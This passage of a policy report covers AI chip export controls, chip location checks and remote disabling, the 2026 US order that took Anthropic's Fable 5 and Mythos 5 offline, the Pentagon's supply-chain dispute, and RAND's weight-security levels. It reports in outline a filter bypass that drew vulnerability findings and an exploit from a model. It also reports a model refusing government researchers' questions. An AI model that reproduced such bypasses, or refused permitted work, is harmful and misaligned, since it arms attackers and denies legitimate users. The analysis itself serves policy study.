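Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale can continue until 17 February 2027. They must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. BIS decides each application on its merits.

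AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Either way, a customer could stay below it and repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months with 757 H100s, which match the arithmetic speed of the H800s used for that run. A customer could also rent that many chips in each of several unconnected data centres. BIS adds up the chips only if the centres work as a unit, which they would have to do to train one large model but not to answer users' questions. The rule will therefore probably restrict frontier training more than inference.

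BIS's restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge intact. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over computing services. Congress has not passed the bill, so BIS is now claiming at least part of a power it previously seemed to think it lacked.

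### What Moonshot and Z.AI stand to lose

People familiar with the two developers expect the rule to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and to double the time between Moonshot's major releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that losing rented chips would mostly affect pre-training. He said the effects of measures against distillation show up sooner because those measures affect post-training.

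The rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because existing rentals could continue into February. The rule's later effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how much each developer relies on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas Nvidia chips more than other Chinese developers do. The rule should hurt Z.AI less than it hurts Moonshot, because Z.AI has been working with Huawei on systems built from Chinese processors.

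Triolo doubts that China's chip industry can yet supply enough computing power for training, and regards 2027 as the test of whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but Chinese developers to become harder to cut off later.

Others will use the chips that Chinese customers give up. Asian data centres have approached American clients, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. That fall may have other causes. If American developers take over the capacity, the rule will help them as well as slow their rivals.

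### Taking the factories by force

A state could also try to seize the factories that make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's, and does most of that work in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

Some people fear that Taiwan's chip factories give China a reason to invade, although China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the factories. A country that controlled them could supply its own developers and cut off everyone else's. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, but she was not announcing government policy.

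Others argue the opposite, that the factories protect Taiwan as a "silicon shield". A war would probably stop production, which would damage China's electronics industry along with everyone else's, and the United States has a strong reason to defend its main source of chips. Export controls weaken this protection. The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it loses if the factories stop, and a state that can't use its rival's chip supply may be content to destroy it. New TSMC factories in Arizona also weaken the shield by making the United States less dependent on Taiwan, though that also means an invader would gain less by taking the island.

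An invader who captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan would probably get very few new chips from them. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands, and need its spare parts and engineers. Many of the chemicals come from Japan, and chip designers depend on American software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that the factories could not operate after an invasion, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely. The staff might also flee or refuse to work.

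An invader might also seize a useful stock of finished chips from warehouses, but invasion would be an expensive way to get chips that Megaspeed could buy. Capture makes much more sense as a way to deny chips to a rival.

### Registries, timed signals and remote disabling

The November rule relies on what data centres tell their suppliers. Some researchers and legislators want evidence from the chips themselves.

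The simplest proposal is a registry that records every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, so that inspectors can check a sample. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of asking for at least one that is missing. The owner might show a different chip with a copied label, so the inspector needs a way to identify each chip electronically.

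A secret key built into the chip can provide this, and can also help to locate the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with the key, which no other chip has, and returns it, while the server measures the time t that the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Each millisecond therefore allows at most 150 km, or about 100 km if the signal goes through optical fibre, where light is slower. A cautious checker uses the larger figure, because part of the route might be a radio link.

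If a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Someone who moves the chip can delay its replies to make it seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

A slow reply proves very little, since network congestion also causes delays. The check also needs trusted servers fairly near the chips. A diverted chip can stay offline, and would then show up as missing, though perhaps months after it left. A skilled thief might also extract the chip's key and put it in a machine near the server. The method can't detect rental, because a company in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Johor without moving it.

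Remote disabling goes further. The manufacturer could send a command that shuts the chip down, but that fails if the chip is offline. Alternatively, the chip could need a licence that expires after, say, 90 days, and stop or slow down unless it receives a new one signed with the manufacturer's key. If nobody renewed a smuggled chip's licence, this would happen without a command.

The signing key would then become a target, because anyone who stole it could issue licences for smuggled chips. Someone who broke into the licence renewal system could stop chips in hospitals, banks and protective AI projects all at once, so a rival could disable a protective project without physical access to its data centre. The government that controls the manufacturer could order the same shutdown.

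### The Chip Security Act and its opponents

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill, in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips to have a means of checking their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report any chips they learned had been moved or tampered with. The bill would also order a study of further security features, but it does not require a kill switch. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

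Nvidia objects to compulsory controls of this kind. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile states a way in. This is a strong objection to remote disabling but a much weaker one to a timed reply, which reveals roughly where a chip is without letting anyone control it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators track their chips, but it is optional, and an operator that plans to smuggle chips won't install it.

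Manufacturers also fear losing customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, says they made more than 70% of their 2025 revenue abroad and that excessive controls could cost them important markets. Foreign buyers may well hesitate to depend on chips that the US government can track or might one day switch off.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the cut-down H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, told Global Times that the controls punish presumed risks instead of proven violations and will speed up investment in Chinese chips. He has a point about the Entity List, but location checks would help an honest company show that its chips had not moved.

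### Whether scarce chips make theft more attractive

Scarce chips limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they also make it more valuable to avoid a training run.

Suppose training a frontier model takes 100 units of compute. A rival with C units can train its own model and run it on the remaining C − 100 units, or steal one and run it on all C. Suppose also that the benefit of running a model grows with the square root of the compute used to run it, because the rival starts with the most valuable uses.

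| Rival's compute C | Benefit if it trains its own | Benefit if it steals | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Denying chips therefore raises the incentive to steal at first, and lowers it only once the rival has too few chips for a training run. The numbers are invented. The gains in the bottom three rows are also too high, because a rival that couldn't train its own model would download a free one. Those gains might almost disappear if the free model were nearly as good as the stolen one. The pattern should hold for skills where free models are far behind, such as writing exploits in April 2026.

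China's large developers seem to be near the dangerous middle of the table. They have trained strong models, and Triolo expects them to keep using the Nvidia chips they already have. American policy also allows some chip sales to China, and in January BIS (2026) set conditions for licensing them, including independent testing in the United States. The November rule stops these companies from renting capacity for large training runs but probably leaves them enough chips to run a stolen model.

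The rule also formally abolished an export control on the weights of advanced models, part of an earlier regulation that BIS had already said it would not enforce. The control would not have stopped a thief, but American developers now have more reason to expect attempted theft and have to rely on their own security to prevent it.

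## Control by the developer's own government: the Fable 5 export order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before BIS abolished its written control on model weights in November 2026, the Commerce Department had used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. The Pentagon had also tried to make the company drop limits on military use, then shut it out of defence contracts. A government can control a developer in these ways without taking possession of any weights or chips.

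### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter's central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The term covered almost anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

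Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Project Glasswing's defenders lost access to Mythos 5 when ordinary customers lost Fable 5.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later.

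Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how these services would get the models or what they would do with them.

### The report that prompted it

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

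David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and said it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

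Anthropic later tested that claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

These are the company's own tests, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an official evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved filters and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, a worldwide ban looks excessive.

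Officials still had some reason to treat a small failure in Fable 5 more seriously than the same failure in a weaker model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a minor bypass of its filters might have been an early sign of a serious one. That would justify testing the filters urgently, but it hardly explains why American defenders had to lose access to Mythos 5 as well.

### How access returned

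On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

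In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation" for their testing and research. Some of this extended nearly two years of work with the government, but a company whose best models depend on the government's permission has little room to refuse.

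### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the order had a plausible legal basis. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical.

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. A customer who sends the model a question, however, receives only an answer and never sees the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export.

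The export rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from a compiled program to something like its source code. Harvard Law Review uses this comparison to counter an argument Commerce could make, that models are different because customers can distil them.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology, for instance if it helped someone develop software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking such answers, but cutting off every foreign user would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers.

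The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person for every purpose, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which found no precedent for this. Lutnick also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which may be a better basis for a worldwide rule. But four House members from both parties asked him in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed the consultation process that goes with that power. Kessler later said that other departments had not conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

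The courts may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried a different approach in its last days in office, with a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted openly available weights and let companies from the United States and certain allies send closed weights to most countries without a licence.

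The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, 18 months before BIS formally abolished the control on weights.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending the weights abroad, or releasing them to certain foreigners | Any export or transfer of the models, which Anthropic took to include use over the internet |
| Developers covered | All above a published threshold | Anthropic |
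| Foreign customers of a model running in the US | Unaffected | Cut off |
| What became of it | Never enforced, then abolished | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The 2025 rule was better suited to preventing theft, because it would have limited how many foreign data centres held copies of the weights. The 2026 order affected only people who used the models through Anthropic. A thief who had copied the weights on 11 June could have kept using them while defenders had no access to the models.

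### The uses Anthropic refused to allow

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Claude in classified systems. It reportedly did so in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera, as cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove its terms' restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and that AI could assemble scattered personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law did not yet adequately address that kind of surveillance.

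The government rejected any restrictions of this kind. Its main worry was that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and people would die as a result. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes a broader case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that an essential supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of its product. Elected governments normally decide how to fight, and a company's managers don't answer to voters. But Anthropic had openly stated its terms, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

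Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This 1950 law lets the government make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would have meant treating Claude as essential and the second would have meant treating it as dangerous.

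Hegseth did not invoke the Act, so it remains unclear whether it could force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model, which would go well beyond filling an order early. Instead, on 3 March, he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. In a social media post, President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

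### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The designation she reviewed relied on a law about sabotage by an adversary, and she found no real evidence that officials feared sabotage. Straight after designating Anthropic, the Pentagon had told the company that the two sides were very close to a contract. Lin permanently blocked that designation and related measures. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers had stressed that AI models are enormous and opaque.

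The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Because the Act covers interference by "any person", the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that an operation it might carry out would break the company's terms. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills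 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a response to a contract term that Anthropic would not accept. The majority also acknowledged that the Pentagon had skipped required steps before the designation, but decided that this had not changed the result, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

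On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged them not to. They had not decided by late November, so the designation was still in force at the start of December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

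Anthropic says its exclusion has lost it billions of dollars of business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, so the designation has not stopped it from paying for chips. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in.

### From licences to ownership

These measures gave the government different amounts of control, and none of them made it the owner of a frontier model.

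| Form of control | What the government can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Stop a developer from supplying a model to certain people, or set terms | Used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then withdrawn with a warning that it could return |
| Compelled supply | Make a developer provide a model or computing power | Threatened under the Defense Production Act, not used |
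| State direction | Decide what a developer builds, when it releases a model and who gets it | Partly in place by agreement |
| Ownership | Hold the weights and chips and employ the staff | Only proposed |

The supply-chain designation is a refusal to buy, so it doesn't fit on this scale, but it can still push a developer towards accepting the government's terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, agencies may be able to use the same law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with their needs.

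The government has gained more say over AI developers mainly through their cooperation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with it on who gets early access. On 26 June another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that leading developers have also agreed to let the government approve who may use their most advanced systems.

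The order's procedure is only partly "voluntary". Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the procedure.

A licence also works much better for stopping a model than for obtaining one. The government switched Fable 5 off in an evening, but it could not have run the model itself without Anthropic's files, chips and engineers. Forcing a developer to supply its model would bring the government closer to running it, but engineers can resign, and a developer that cooperates grudgingly may not produce very good work.

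### The case for a national project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level ability. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI examined what such a programme would need. The report is mainly concerned with security. It argues that private developers and their data centres are not ready for Chinese spies and saboteurs, and that adequate protection may be impossible to add once a data centre is built.

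A government could vet staff, use intelligence about planned attacks, and guard a site in ways that a company can't. It could also merge several developers, leaving a rival fewer places to steal from. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that a rival gets at least one copy is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A single merged project could have a 40% chance of losing its weights, twice that of each company, and a rival would still be less likely to get a copy.

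A merger would also end the race between American companies, so the merged project could spend longer on testing if it were far enough ahead of foreign competitors. And if frontier AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, many people would rather have it controlled by an elected government than by a few executives.

### The case against it

The same merger would make sabotage much more effective. With four separate developers, each with a 20% chance of being put out of action, the chance of losing all four is 0.2⁴, about one in 600. A single project with that risk would stop completely one year in five. Rivals could also direct all their spies at it, so its chance of having its weights stolen might rise well above the 20% each company faced.

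Rivals may also find a national project more frightening. In the earlier example, a rival gained by striking first if it put the chance of hostility above 10%. Suppose it puts that chance at 5% for a company that sells a programming assistant and 15% for a defence ministry's secret programme. It would then attack only the ministry's programme. The difference shrinks if rivals already assume that Washington can take over any American developer. Anthropic's refusal gave them some evidence that its models were not automatically weapons, and a national project could not provide such evidence.

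A merger would also concentrate power at home. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes, the company could go to court, and a judge stopped part of what the Pentagon did. If the government had owned Claude, the disagreement would have been internal and probably secret. An official who controlled the only frontier model could use it for surveillance or against political opponents, with far fewer people able to object. Private ownership is a weak safeguard, because another developer can accept the terms that Anthropic refused, but it is better than none.

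Staffing would be a more practical problem. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models for about two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worried the government. It would also make foreign staff harder to recruit. A classified project would have these problems permanently.

### Protecting a project from its own government

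A national project could reduce the danger of abuse by requiring several bodies to agree before a new model is trained or its safeguards are changed. Congress, the courts and independent inspectors could each have their own access to the model, so that the executive would not be the only branch able to use it. The project could also keep permanent records of what officials asked the model to do, and let outside experts check the model's training for hidden loyalty to a person or faction.

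These measures would slow the work and make theft easier by giving more people access to the secrets. They would also work only if officials kept following them in an emergency. The Pentagon skipped required steps before designating Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit let the designation stand.

Developers could instead train the model to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. That protection would be harder to bypass quickly, because someone would have to retrain the model. But the government's case against Anthropic rested partly on Claude's refusals, and the majority in Washington accepted that a model's training can make it a supply-chain risk. A military that objects to such refusals in models it buys would probably not train its own models to make them either.

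### What developers disclose and where they build

A developer that fears government control has a reason to say less in public about its models. Mayer Brown observes that the reported hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, and much of the evidence for those abilities came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's complaints about distillation also support the argument that access to a model amounts to an export.

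Telling the government privately did not protect Anthropic either. It spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AISI, but still received the order three days after release. Saying nothing is still risky, given Kessler's warning. Developers will probably disclose more to officials in private and less to the public, which would leave outsiders less able to judge a restriction when the government imposes one.

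Research on safeguards could suffer too, because a developer may be less willing to let outsiders look for bypasses if a report of a narrow one can take its model offline worldwide. Anthropic has nonetheless invited researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5, and it is drafting a common scale of their severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much extra ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government, too, needs a standard way to assess such risks, as well as proportionate remedies, and currently has neither. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a clear and fair process.

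Moving abroad would be a poor way for an American developer to escape government control. The June order covered transfers of the models to any country, so the developer would have needed a licence to take the weights with it. It would have to leave before it had anything worth controlling. It would then depend on another government for protection, and probably still on American chips.

Foreign customers can leave more easily. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight, and a Japanese developer, Sakana, advertised its new model as free of export-control risk, according to Lawfare. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation, where the possibility alone that the United States could deny others the use of GPS led Europe to build its own system, despite decades of alliance.

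The quickest alternative is a model whose weights anyone can download, and no government can withdraw copies that users already have. These models are still weaker at hacking, so allied defenders who switched would have worse tools for finding flaws. In tests by AISI and CAISI in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Customers who run such a model on their own machines also control its safeguards, so each move away from American services leaves another capable model in use that the US government cannot restrict.

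## The security levels proposed for model weights, from RAND's report to the SL5 standard

A government can order a developer to switch off a model, but the order has no effect on a stolen copy. Protecting the weights from theft is mostly the developer's job, and how hard that is depends on the attacker, because measures that stop a hobbyist will barely slow an intelligence agency.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should keep out. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In March 2026 a group of engineers published a first draft of a standard for SL5.

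RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's design, and many colleagues need to know it, whereas the weights file is enormous and hardly anyone needs to read all of it. Even so, RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. The models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, leaked through outsiders to whom the companies had given copies.

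### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. The others came from government security work, the security industry and the study of insider threats. With their help, RAND compiled 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Methods | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in the developer's software |
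| Compromising credentials | 4 | Somebody's password or access key |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A weakness in the system that checks permissions |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A mistake in the set-up, or a poorly guarded second copy |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Features of AI models and the software around them |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, stray signals, or a way into an isolated network |
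| Physical access | 7 | Getting into the building, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier's product, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or a planted employee |

RAND generally listed an attack method only if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real target. It made exceptions for methods that several experts vouched for based on secret knowledge, and for new methods that most of those who commented expected to see soon. The list includes distillation, which doesn't involve stealing weights, because RAND also wanted to cover mimicry of models.

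RAND then asked the experts to rate how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings assumed a single operation against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. After several rounds of comments and some workshops, RAND chose the score around which opinions seemed to centre, and rejected claims that known attacks contradicted.

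RAND used these scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. A defence against a method goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and more than 1 for states. A company that plans only for criminals can ignore those eight, and RAND suspects that many companies have never considered them.

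### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and professionals who attack at random | Standard cloud security, two-step login, access limited to those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
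| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protected processors, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, suppliers of exceptional reliability |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 mostly consists of good industry practice applied everywhere, and it is weakest against insiders. At SL3, a developer starts to plan for insiders like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's hardware secrets for about a year.

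RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops 70% of attackers, two layers let 9% through, four let through 0.8%, and eight let through fewer than one in 10,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to bribe that person.

Extra effort in one category does not make up for neglect in another. A developer with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a technician with physical access to the hardware, or from a forgotten backup.

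RAND describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a set of compliance rules. The levels also don't specify which one a developer needs, because that depends on what its model can do.

### What expert estimates cannot show

The scores are opinions about attacks that mostly happen in secret. RAND points out that counting known attacks would make states look weaker than they are, because victims often don't notice the best operations for years and governments rarely publicise them. Asking experts with secret knowledge helps, but outsiders can't check their answers.

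The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about states. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A score near the middle of that range may therefore reflect almost no expert's view. Most experts also commented on fewer than half of the methods.

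The scores also can't be converted directly into the chance of losing a model, because each covers one attempt at one step. If a single operation had a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But a theft usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them unnoticed, which lowers the overall chance.

The estimates are also from 2024, before any model could write exploits as Claude Mythos Preview does. RAND treated large stocks of unknown software flaws as something mainly states have. Such models have probably put some of these methods within reach of weaker attackers. Defenders can use the models too, so the net effect on the levels is hard to guess.

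RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that has to work in secret. It expects developers to have a much harder time protecting model weights from their own country's intelligence services if those services are willing to use state power at home.

### From "lock down the labs" to a draft standard

In June 2024, soon after RAND's report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to "lock down the labs" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American developers to leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and thought protecting their research secrets was as urgent as protecting their weights. That period has passed, and the prediction can't be confirmed or refuted from public records. The series did a lot to make state espionage a normal topic in AI policy, but it called for action without working out the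 engineering.

The SL5 Task Force began work on that engineering in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for making that option available.

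Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. At that point a model may be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, and other states would badly want to steal it or stop it. The draft is therefore meant to protect research secrets, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, as well as the weights.

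### Why the standard begins with buildings, chips and staff

The first draft of the SL5 standard covers only measures that take more than six months to put in place, such as a shielded building around a working data centre. A developer must already have these if it is to switch to SL5 within six months. The draft leaves most ordinary security controls for later versions, since a developer can change things like its password rules in a week.

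**Buildings.** Thiergart and colleagues start from the US rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Metal shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers give off. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. They may not bring in wireless devices.

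A chip can't multiply by the weights while they are encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to decrypt them only inside itself and to block the computer that controls it from reading them, in case an attacker has taken over that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers have to build in protections like these before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that wants better-protected chips in 2029 needs to be talking to manufacturers now.

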